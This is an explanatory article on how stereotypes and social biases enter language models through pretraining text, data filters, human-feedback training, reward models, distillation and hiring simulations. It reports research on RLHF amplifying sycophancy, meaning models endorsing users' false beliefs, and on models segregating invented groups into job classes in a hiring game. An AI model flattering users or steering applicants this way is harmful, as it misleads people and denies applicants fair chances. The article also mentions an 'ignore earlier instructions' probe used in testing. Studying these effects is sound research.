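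A better test compares sentence pairs within a single checkpoint. For each pair, the researchers used samples of the model's own pretraining corpus to calculate the difference in PMI between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped wording, as in the Italian example. They counted two words as co-occurring if they were within 40 words of each other. They then ranked the pairs by this difference and by the model's preference for the stereotype, and correlated the two rankings after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length.

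Before training there was no positive correlation. It was consistently positive from step 2,000 onwards in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both benchmarks, and stayed fairly stable in OLMo 2 through post-training. So the models favoured stereotypes most where their own corpora did. This does not prove that the counts caused the preferences, since a corpus that often puts two words together probably also promotes the stereotype in ways that counting misses. Identifying the documents responsible requires other methods.

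### What later training leaves in place

A stable score could hide a change inside the model, if post-training replaced one source of bias with another. To check, Yahia and colleagues used a technique called activation patching on small models from several families. They first recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, while it processed a sentence pair. Next they added random noise to the word that names the group, such as "Italy", which disrupted the preference for the stereotype. Finally they restored one of the original activations and measured how much of the preference came back:

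share recovered = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the model's average preference for the stereotyped sentences, measured in log-probability. If the preference is 0.10 in the clean run, 0.02 with noise and 0.08 after the repair, repairing that activation recovers 0.06 of the 0.08 lost, or 75%.

The same positions and layers mattered before and after post-training. When the researchers swapped activations between each base model and the assistant made from it, the transplanted activations worked about as well as the model's own. Post-training appears to have left the internal basis of the stereotypes largely intact in these models, though it changed their strength a little. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. Preference training may still change what an assistant writes in a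 conversation, which these sentence probabilities do not measure.

The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters. Leading commercial models also begin by predicting text, so it is reasonable to expect them to learn associations in the same way, and perhaps as early. Outsiders can't check this because they don't have the checkpoints or the training corpora. Small models are also poor guides to behaviour in complicated tasks. When Yahia and colleagues tried a multiple-choice bias test, the 1B and 7B models strongly favoured particular answer letters, which could push their bias scores towards zero regardless of the stereotypes they had learned.

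Large models may also act differently from what their pretraining would suggest. The newer models in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit did not favour White-sounding names, though their training text very likely contained the usual racial stereotypes.

### Changing the text to see what happens

Experiments that change the training text give stronger evidence than correlations. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) ran one such experiment in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, which studied the tendency to praise one's own group and disparage others. They had 56 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", collected 2,000 sentences from each model, and used a separate program to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

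Across the pooled models, the odds of a positive sentence were 1.93 times as high after "We are" as after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 2.15 times as high after "They are". Human-written sentences from four pretraining corpora showed the same tendencies, with odds ratios of 1.68 and 1.69. Most of the models did not differ significantly from this human average.

The researchers then further trained models from three families, GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ, on tweets by US Republicans or Democrats. This raised the ratio for positive "We are" sentences from 1.86 to 4.61, and the ratio for negative "They are" sentences from 1.82 to 6.50. One GPT-2 model trained on Republican tweets completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America".

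The researchers retrained the smallest GPT-2 on edited versions of the data to see which tweets mattered. Removing half of the positive "we" sentences or half of the negative "they" sentences made only a slight difference. Removing all of both kinds reduced both biases to about the original GPT-2's level or lower. Only the text differed between these versions, so it must explain the change in bias.

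These models are now old and mostly small, and the experiment added the partisan text in concentrated form at the end of training. The same tweets scattered through a pretraining corpus might have had much less effect. The researchers chose this method because training models from scratch on text without such biases would have cost too much.

### Whose writing reaches the model

Developers train language models on a selection of what people write. Most start with web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). They then identify the language of each page, remove duplicates and apply quality filters. Caliskan and colleagues point out that different languages can carry different cultural associations. The choice of languages therefore affects which stereotypes a model learns, and a model trained mostly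 on American web pages will learn mostly American stereotypes.

A quality filter needs an example of good text. CCNet's developers trained a simple language model on Wikipedia and used it to judge how closely web pages resembled Wikipedia. Other developers train a classifier to sort good documents from bad ones, and judge it by how well models trained on the chosen documents do on general benchmarks. These methods produce more capable models at lower cost. But Gururangan and colleagues found that filters based on Wikipedia and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

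In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how much African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, appears in 12 pretraining corpora. A classifier identified it as the most likely variety in 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered, and in 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, which includes only text that looks educational. Most of the 16 filters they tested were less likely to keep African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

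The C4 corpus exists in two versions, with and without a blocklist filter that removes any page containing certain words. The filter cut the total from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%, but it cut the documents in African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%.

Even these small numbers are probably too high. Three native speakers checked a sample of the documents the classifier had found in C4 and saw features of African American Language in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. Some documents with these features were song lyrics or posts by companies imitating the style. The researchers also report that more than a quarter of the texts may be inappropriate for a model to generate and may reinforce stereotypes. That figure is less certain because the annotators showed almost no agreement about which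 texts were stereotypical.

Filters can also remove writing about a group, whoever wrote it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, they compared how often each filter flagged mentions of different groups. The list of sexual words behind C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while two filters that use trained classifiers flagged only 8.1% and 0.4% of those sentences. A list of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people.

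Two linguistics students then reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the filters' error rate on ordinary web text could be quite different. According to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), filters meant to select for quality show a different pattern, leaving most toxic text in place and affecting mentions of men the most.

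A filter that removes harmless text about a group can make the remaining text more hostile. Suppose 1,000 passages mention a group and 100 of them are hostile. If a word list removes 60% of the harmless passages but only 20% of the hostile ones, 360 harmless and 80 hostile passages remain, and the hostile share rises from 10% to about 18%.

### Does a different corpus make a less biased model?

Neither the study of African American Language nor the audit of filters trained a model on the filtered text. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that other researchers had trained with the same architecture and amount of text, but on different corpora, or data recipes. Five of these recipes mixed different proportions of DCLM-Baseline, which consists of heavily filtered web pages, and Dolma 1.7, which combines web pages with sources such as Reddit and computer code.

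| Share of DCLM-Baseline in the mixture | CrowS-Pairs bias score | StereoSet bias score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| 50% | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| 75% | 58.6% | 63.5% |
| 100% | 59.2% | 61.9% |

On StereoSet, the model trained on the 75% mixture scored as more biased than the models trained on either corpus alone. This difference may be due to chance, because each score has a margin of error of a little over two points and the interval for the 75% mixture overlaps those for both pure corpora. If the difference is real, a developer cannot predict the bias of a mixture by averaging the biases of its parts. On CrowS-Pairs, by contrast, the scores rise with the share of DCLM-Baseline.

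Removing a data source suspected of carrying bias did not reliably reduce measured bias. Without Reddit data, the Dolma model's gender scores moved closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but its race scores moved in opposite directions. Removing FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for stereotypes about physical appearance.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Training starts from random parameters and goes through the documents in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their seeds. The overall scores varied by 3.9 points on CrowS-Pairs and 2.9 points on StereoSet, which is more than the gap between the 75% mixture and pure DCLM-Baseline.

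Scores for physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. That category has only 72 sentence pairs, so the 19-point spread is a difference of 14 pairs. If every choice were a coin flip, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 5.9 points, which matches what the researchers measured. The spread may therefore reflect the small size of the test as much as any real difference between the models. Either way, one training run is not enough to tell whether a training recipe changes this kind of bias.

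Quality filters also had mixed effects. Keeping the 10% of documents that one classifier rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one web corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for DCLM-Baseline. The lowest CrowS-Pairs score of all 25 recipes, 52.0%, came from keeping the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline as rated by the FineWeb-Edu classifier. This score was 7 points below that of unfiltered DCLM-Baseline, and the two intervals do not overlap. But Deas and colleagues found the least African American Language in the FineWeb-Edu corpus, so a developer who used its classifier to reduce stereotypes might also remove most of the writing in that variety of English.

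## What does training on human feedback do to bias?

Filtering the pretraining text does not reliably remove stereotypes, so developers usually begin post-training with a base model that contains many of them. Feedback training then makes prejudiced answers less common if the raters who compare responses dislike them, and more common if the raters slightly prefer them, perhaps without noticing. The size of the change can be calculated with two formulas and depends on how hard the developer trains the model to please the raters.

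### From comparisons to a policy

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in reward into a probability:

P(raters prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Here r(y) is the reward for response y. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. Solving for the rewards gives

r(y) − r(y′) = ln [ P / (1 − P) ]

Suppose raters see pairs of equally good answers, one of which relies on a stereotype, and they choose the stereotyped answer 55% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices exactly will score that answer ln(55/45), or about 0.20, higher than the other. A rater who looked back over a few dozen comparisons would probably not notice the preference.

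The developer then trains the language model to raise its reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. The best possible policy under that penalty is

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where π_base(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives to response y for prompt x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty and a stronger push towards reward. (Some papers use β for the penalty itself, so their β is the inverse of this one.)

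If the base model stereotypes in 30% of its answers, then at β = 1 the weight of those answers rises from 0.30 to 0.30 × e^0.20, or 0.366, while the others keep their weight of 0.70. The stereotyped share becomes 0.366 / 1.066, or about 34%. At β = 5 it becomes 54%.

| How often raters choose the stereotyped answer | Share before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 30% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
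| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 30% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 60% | 30% | 39% | 76% | 96% |

By the same arithmetic, feedback training can nearly eliminate the stereotype when raters lean slightly against it, but impartial raters leave the model's bias unchanged.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule. For any measurable trait g of a response, as long as g is bounded,

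average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^βr) / Z

A trait becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward across the base model's own responses to the prompt. The researchers study sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief, but the theorem also applies to other traits. The trait could be whether an answer contains a stereotype, scored 1 or 0, or the salary that a model recommends to a woman.

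The exponential gives extra weight to the highest-scoring responses. Suppose 30% of answers are stereotyped, and a tenth of those are crude while the rest are mild. Raters choose a crude answer over a neutral one only 1% of the time, but they choose a mild one over a neutral one 60% of the time. The average reward is then slightly lower for stereotyped answers than for neutral ones, yet at β = 1 the stereotyped share rises to 37%. Crude answers fall from 3% to 0.03%, so a developer who checked only for slurs would think the training had worked, even though mild answers grow from 27% to almost 37%.

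A developer can also use the reward model without changing the language model, by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. This can amplify a bias even more. If each answer has a 30% chance of containing a stereotype that raters prefer, and the answers are otherwise identical, the best of four will contain the stereotype unless all four avoid it. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, even if the raters' preference is slight. Real answers differ in many other ways, which would dilute the effect.

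Shapira and colleagues tested this kind of selection on sycophancy. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong guess to each prompt, and generated 64 responses that endorsed the guess and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. As the researchers sampled more answers per prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsements had the higher average score and fell on the others, consistent with the theory. They did not repeat the test with stereotypes. Real training also only approximates the ideal policy, so the percentages in the table illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

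### Who the raters are

A lean of 55% could come from the choice of raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes raters as paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors, and reviews research on how annotators differ. Sap and colleagues found that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which language they label as toxic. Santy and colleagues found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with people who are Western, white, college-educated and young. Both findings concern labelled data in general, not the comparisons used to train any particular chatbot.

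An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot record that two groups of raters disagree. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 three quarters of the time, and the other 20% have the opposite preference. Across all raters, answer 1 wins 65% of the comparisons. If the base model gives the two answers equally often, training at β = 1 reproduces this split. At β = 5, answer 1 reaches 96%, and the answer the smaller group prefers almost disappears.

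Raters may also reward responses that match what they already believe. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater who shares a user's misconception will tend to choose the response that endorses it. They conjecture, but have not tested, that this is most common when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses. The same reasoning would apply to stereotypes, because a rater who believes a stereotype may think the stereotyped answer is accurate.

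Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that a rater's judgments also vary with the rater's state. Someone under sustained strain, for example from reading about violence and self-harm all day, might begin to favour responses that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction f of the comparisons come from raters in this state, and it moves their preference by δ, the average preference moves by

f × δ

If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the average moves by 3 points, so an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the reward gap goes from 0 to 0.12. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions would average out random mistakes, but it does not shrink this gap.

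Shared working conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If raters work in groups of n and judgments within each group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 provides about as much information as 48 independent raters.

These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not claim that strain has affected any deployed model. Their hypothesis is also more about emotional tone than social groups. But the arithmetic is the same for any bias that many raters share.

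### What the reward model adds

A reward model can be biased even if its raters are impartial. Developers make one by further training an existing language model to output a score, so the reward model starts with whatever the language model learned from its training text.

In earlier work, Christian and other researchers noticed that two reward models scored different answers highest, even though the same developer had trained them on the same preference data. When the prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama favored variations of "Freedom".

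*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed this up by testing ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question. It used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (individual goals) and communion (relationships). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words such as "friends" lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing instead. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, before any feedback training.

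The researchers also trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start of training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In these experiments, reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Another pair of models still showed a gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its preferences.

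A preference for "Freedom" over "Love" is not a bias against any social group, but a reward model that can inherit it from pretraining could presumably inherit a stereotype in the same way. Pretraining would then enter the formula twice, the language model's through π_base and the reward model's through r. In the earlier example, raters who split 50 to 50 left the stereotyped share at 30%. With the same raters, a reward model that added a gap of 0.20 in favor of the stereotyped answer would raise the share to 54% at β = 5.

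Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, looked for stereotypes in reward models directly. They ran 27 models and analysed five leading ones in detail, using 2,123 pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations from StereoSet, one of the two benchmarks in the study of OLMo 2 and Pythia checkpoints. The results for Skywork-8B, a widely downloaded reward model built on Llama, show why a total can mislead. The original scores are log-odds, which convert to these percentages:

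| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Pairs in which the stereotyped continuation scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

The total of 51% is close to neutral only because opposite errors cancel. The other leading models followed a similar pattern. All five scored gender stereotypes higher than their opposites, and four did so for professions. All five leaned against religious stereotypes and four against racial ones, while the fifth was neutral on race. The religious results are the least certain because there were so few pairs that only one model's lean was statistically significant.

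Ghazaryan and Dönmez infer that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotypes but leave gender and occupational ones. This may be because raters and developers pay more attention to some prejudices than to others, but the choice of base model could also be a cause. Reward models that ranked higher on RewardBench, a standard test, tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, but this relationship largely vanished among models built on the same family of base models.

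Two tests of the same bias can also give different results. On WinoGender, which compares sentences that differ only in a pronoun, the reward model ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between male and female versions. On StereoSet, it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models, choosing them in 67% of pairs. A model can score "he" and "she" equally on average and still score each higher where it fits the stereotype.

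One of the five reward models, InternLM2-7B, leaned against stereotypes overall, but it also scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. The other four chose the coherent sentence 87 to 95% of the time. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B switched to favouring both the coherent sentences and the stereotypes, so its apparent fairness depended on the wording of the prompt. The study did not use any of these reward models to train a language model, so it shows which answers would get more reward, but not how much a finished chatbot would change.

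### How much of a skew reaches the finished model?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured the effect of the last step by controlling the data. They took questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and compared the answers of Democrats with those of Republicans, college graduates with people with a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions where the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale.

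For each comparison, they built eleven training corpora in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They trained three base models with seven or eight billion parameters along five paths that combined imitation, DPO and GRPO in different orders. Only the last stage of each path used one of these eleven corpora. Any earlier stages used a balanced corpus, so that the models began the last stage with little preference for either group.

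The researchers then counted how often each model sided with each group. After imitation on a corpus in which 60% of the answers were Democratic, a Llama model sided with the Democrats on 72% of the questions where it matched either party. With 40% Democratic answers, it did so on 26%. Amplification is the distance by which a model overshoots its corpus, so here it was 12 and 14 percentage points. Averaged over the three models, the three comparisons and the eight unequal mixtures that contained both groups' answers, the five paths gave these results:

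| Training path | Amplification on questions covered in training | Amplification on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | +15.4 points | −5.0 points |
| Imitation, then DPO | +16.5 points | −6.6 points |
| Imitation, then GRPO | +8.9 points | −7.7 points |
| Imitation, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 points | −10.3 points |
| Imitation, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 points | −8.8 points |

The highest possible average is 25 points, because a model cannot agree with a group more than 100% of the time. On covered questions, which the models had seen only in reworded form, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, comparison and path showed amplification. Amplification was weakest on the two paths that ended with GRPO. On questions the training data had not covered, models still moved towards the group that dominated the corpus, but usually by less than the corpus leaned.

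Some of the amplification comes from how the researchers scored answers. They recorded only the model's most probable answer, so a model that gave the majority's answer a probability of 60% would count as choosing it every time. When they used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell on every path, most for imitation, but did not disappear.

DPO also has a built-in tendency to amplify the majority's preferences. In theory it leads to the same ideal policy as RLHF, and the penalty in this experiment corresponds to β = 10 in the formula above. A 60 to 40 split in the comparisons would multiply the odds of the majority's answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, raising its probability from 50% to 98%. After DPO on that mixture, the Llama model sided with Democrats on 75% of the questions. A share of questions is not strictly comparable to a probability, but the training seems to have stopped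 well short of the ideal policy.

GRPO learns from differences between responses. For each prompt, the program picked one group's answer at random, in proportion to the mixture, and rewarded whichever of eight sampled responses matched it. If all eight samples choose the same option, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its samples rarely differ, which would explain why a later GRPO stage amplifies so little. If so, the small figure in the table partly reflects a model that has stopped learning, and would not mean that GRPO represents the two groups more faithfully.

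Having the models reason before answering mostly removed the amplification. They still agreed more with groups that contributed more to the corpus, but agreement now stayed close to each group's share of the data. In the training examples for imitation and DPO, another language model had written the reasoning to support an answer chosen in advance, so the result may not carry over to models that learn to reason by solving problems.

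Amplification also appeared with different random seeds, in models that had already been through a company's own post-training, and when the researchers added five times as many general-knowledge questions to the imitation data. But when they reversed the order of the answer options, the models usually leaned towards the opposite group. The models had apparently learned in part to favour high or low option numbers, which in these surveys often correspond to strong or weak agreement. The experiment therefore shows that training can amplify a skew in its data, but it is weaker evidence that the models acquired anything like a political outlook.

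### What balanced data can undo

A developer who finds such a skew might try further training on balanced data. Liu and colleagues tested this on eleven Llama models, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of imitation, on a corpus with between 40% and 60% Democratic answers, brought every model back to an even split.

Balanced DPO data left the models close to where they had started, and the formula for the ideal policy explains why. When each side wins half of the comparisons, the reward gap is ln(50/50) = 0, so training multiplies the probabilities of both answers by the same number and preserves the old preference. To bring a 90 to 10 preference to even at β = 1, the other side would have to win 90% of the comparisons. At β = 10 it would need only about 55%, if training reached the ideal policy. In the experiment, too, models with a stronger initial preference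 needed a larger majority of opposing answers.

When DPO and then GRPO followed imitation, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the 11 Qwen models and 8 of the 11 OLMo models could not return to an even split on any mixture. GRPO can reward only the answers that a model samples, and a model with an extreme preference may almost never sample the other side's answer. So the training path that amplified preferences least also made existing ones hardest to reverse. An alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response shows the unwanted trait, but this requires a reliable way to detect the trait.

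Two models can agree with Democrats equally often but differ in how readily they switch sides when told to. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore their earlier instructions and give the opposing party's answer. Models that had started out neutral and become Democratic in a second stage of training switched sides on 39% of the questions where they had sided with Democrats, compared with 14% for models that had been Democratic from the first stage.

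The researchers also halved the changes made in the last stage of training. This flipped 59% of the answers in models that had gone from Republican to Democratic in two stages, compared with 1% in models that had been Democratic throughout. The old preference evidently remained beneath the new one, and testing the finished model's opinions would not have revealed it.

### Preferences that spread through unrelated tasks

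Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one's answers, a process called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether a preference would spread this way even if the answers had nothing to do with opinions. They used pairs of Llama models as teachers, one leaning towards each group, and had each teacher answer 5,000 questions from a set of maths problems, a general-knowledge test or a test of common sense. They then trained three kinds of smaller model to reproduce those answers.

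The smaller models picked up a little of the preference. On the covered survey questions, the two teachers in a pair differed by an average of 62.8 percentage points in their agreement with a group. The gap between their students was 5.6 points for OLMo 2 1B, 3.6 for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.5 for Qwen3 1.7B. The average gap was positive for every training path, every set of questions and every kind of student.

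The preference spread through the general-knowledge test, where the options had letters, and through the maths problems, which had no options, so the numbering of options cannot fully explain it. Numbering may have contributed on the common-sense test, where the options were numbered and some teachers chose "1" far more often than others, a habit a student could have copied. Liu and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. The effect is small, but a developer who searched the maths answers for prejudice would probably find nothing to remove.

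### Why stereotype scores can stay still while answers move

These shifts seem to conflict with the finding by Yahia and colleagues that post-training barely changed how strongly models preferred stereotyped sentences. Liu and colleagues ran one of the same benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs, on their own models. Their training lowered the score by about two to four points relative to the base models, but the mixture of opinions made little difference, so models could side with opposite parties and still have nearly the same stereotype score.

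The training data are one reason. Feedback changes a trait only if it favours or penalises that trait, directly or indirectly, and answers to survey questions about politics may have little connection with stereotypes about nurses or Italians. The same may be true of much ordinary preference data, in which people compare responses for helpfulness and accuracy. If raters are impartial about a stereotype, or seldom see two responses that differ in it, the difference in reward stays near zero and training barely changes the stereotype.

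The two measures also differ in that CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, whereas the survey test records its answer to a question. Feedback training acts on responses to prompts, so it can change what an assistant tells a user without much effect on which sentence the model rates as more probable. It can also suppress open stereotypes while leaving subtler biases, such as prejudice against speakers of a dialect.

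A third benchmark, DiscrimEval, is closer to the decisions that matter in practice. It uses prompts that describe a person's age, gender and race and require a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the influence of those characteristics on the decision did vary with the opinion mixture, especially when one party supplied nearly all the answers. The direction was inconsistent, so a developer could not have predicted from the corpus whether the decisions would become more or less biased.

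## Can a system acquire a bias that its training data does not contain?

A system can develop a bias from the results of its own decisions, even if the groups involved are equal and its training data never mentioned them. Unlike a stereotype in a web corpus or a bias among raters, this bias does not exist before training starts. It can arise because a system that chooses between options usually gets results only for the ones it picked, so each choice affects what it can learn next. Earlier decision-makers leave a similar gap in a prediction tool's data, but here the system makes the selection itself.

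### Why early bad luck can last

Researchers study this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown chances of paying out, and each pull gives information only about the machine pulled. The gambler can exploit, by pulling the machine with the best record so far, or explore, by trying another at the risk of losing money. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) applies the idea to employers, who find out how well someone works only by hiring them.

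Suppose an employer recruits from two groups, and 80% of the people in each would succeed. It hires one person from each group, and from then on always hires from the group with the better success rate so far. There is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that the person from group A succeeds and the person from group B fails. Group B's success rate is then 0%. Group A's rate will fall towards 80% but never reach 0%, so the employer never hires from group B again. The reverse is equally likely, so 32% of such employers permanently shut out one of two equal groups after a single bad hire.

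If early results happen to make a group look better than it is, the employer keeps hiring from it, and later results correct the mistake. An estimate that is too low persists because the employer stops hiring from the group and so gets no new results that could correct it. Collecting more data doesn't help, because all of it is about the other group.

The employer can avoid this by exploring. If it fills one job in ten at random, about 10 of the next 200 hires will come from group B, enough to show that the first failure was unrepresentative. Another common rule gives each group a bonus for uncertainty:

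score = success rate so far + c × √(ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of hires, n is the number from this group, and c sets how much the employer explores. Group B's bonus grows while the employer hires no one from that group, because t rises and n stays at 1. With c at 0.5 and group A's success rate near 80%, the employer tries group B again after about 40 hires.

People often explore too little as well. Psychologists have usually explained false stereotypes by people's motives, mental limitations or lack of information. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) argues that they can also result from exploring in a way that makes sense for the individual at the time.

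### Four invented groups

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested language models on a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city whose residents belong to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the player sees a job opening and four applicants, one from each group, with no other information about them. The player picks one, learns whether that person was a good fit, and earns a point if so. The player isn't told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job.

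The 20 jobs belong to four classes, according to whether people associate them with warmth, competence, both or neither. Doctors are in the class with both, for example, and janitors in the class with neither. The stratification index measures how strongly a player steers each group into particular classes:

SI = log₂ 4 − average of H(p) over the four groups

where p gives the shares of a group's hires in each class, and H(p) = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ is their entropy. Entropy is 2 when a group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 when they are all in one class. The index therefore runs from 0 for an even spread to 2 for complete segregation.

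The last column of the table gives an example for each score, in which every group has one main class and the rest of its hires are spread evenly over the other three.

| Who made the hires | Stratification index | Equivalent share of a group's hires in its main class |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 52% |
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each answer | 0.89 | 78% |
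| Average of the frontier models | 1.39 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 | 97% |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, which rarely fall evenly into four classes. The researchers ran 30 games for each model and type of prompt, and took the human figure from an earlier experiment with American online workers.

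The models in the table date from 2025 or before. By July 2026 the researchers had also tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*. It reported that the models scored 65% higher than people. Since 1.39 is also 65% higher than 0.84, the overall result seems to have changed little. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reported the same month that o3 had the most stratified results of the 15 models tested.

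The high success rate helps to explain these scores. A player who sticks with a group until someone fails will make ten hires on average before switching, and each class has only about ten openings in the whole game. One early success can therefore settle who gets a class of jobs for most of the game. Sticking with a group also doesn't lower the models' expected score, since any way of assigning the jobs earns 36 points on average. The applicants lose out, because a Weki who would make a good doctor may never get the chance.

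When the researchers cut the chance of success to 10%, most hires failed and the models switched groups more often. Stratification fell, though not always to the level of random assignment. Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 when it reasoned first. GPT-4o did well in this version, so the researchers tested it on a more realistic one, where each job's success rate matched the model's own estimate of how many people could do it. The estimates ranged from 6% to 87%. Its stratification score rose to 0.82 for direct answers, close to the human score in the original game, and to 0.60 with reasoning.

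### Did the models bring the bias with them?

A group that became doctors in one game could easily become janitors in the next. Wu and colleagues measured how much each group's jobs differed between games, on a scale where 0 means an identical pattern every time. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47. If the models had associated invented names such as "Tufa" with certain jobs before the game began, the same group should have ended up in the same jobs each time.

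The researchers replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and used jobs that Americans stereotypically associate with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still had high stratification scores, from 1.21 to 1.52, but the variation between games fell to 0.14–0.30. With real groups, the models mostly repeated associations they already had.

Claude Sonnet 4 is a possible exception among the results for invented groups. When it answered directly, its variation between games was 0.30, no higher than in some tests with real groups. The researchers also asked models to fill a single vacancy with no earlier rounds to learn from, and pooled 400 choices for each model. Claude Sonnet 4, again answering directly, had the highest stratification index, at 0.23, and most other models scored much lower. The researchers considered 0.23 low because random assignment scores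 0.25 in a 40-round game, but 400 random choices would score only about 0.02. Some of this model's very high score may therefore reflect a preference it started with.

The model learns during the game without any change to its parameters. Each new prompt follows a record of the earlier hires and their results, which the model uses to make its next choice. A new conversation starts without that record, so the model's impressions are lost. A hiring agent that stores notes about past decisions could keep these impressions much longer. Tech Brew reports one expert's concern that models with better memory may rely too heavily on past behaviour.

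Training does give models a tendency to generalise from a few examples, even if it gives them no opinion about the Tufa. In every model family the researchers tested, newer and larger models stratified more. Claude Sonnet 4's stratification score for direct answers was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models usually do better on BBQ, a benchmark that checks single answers for stereotypes, but the models that scored well on it tended to stratify more in the game.

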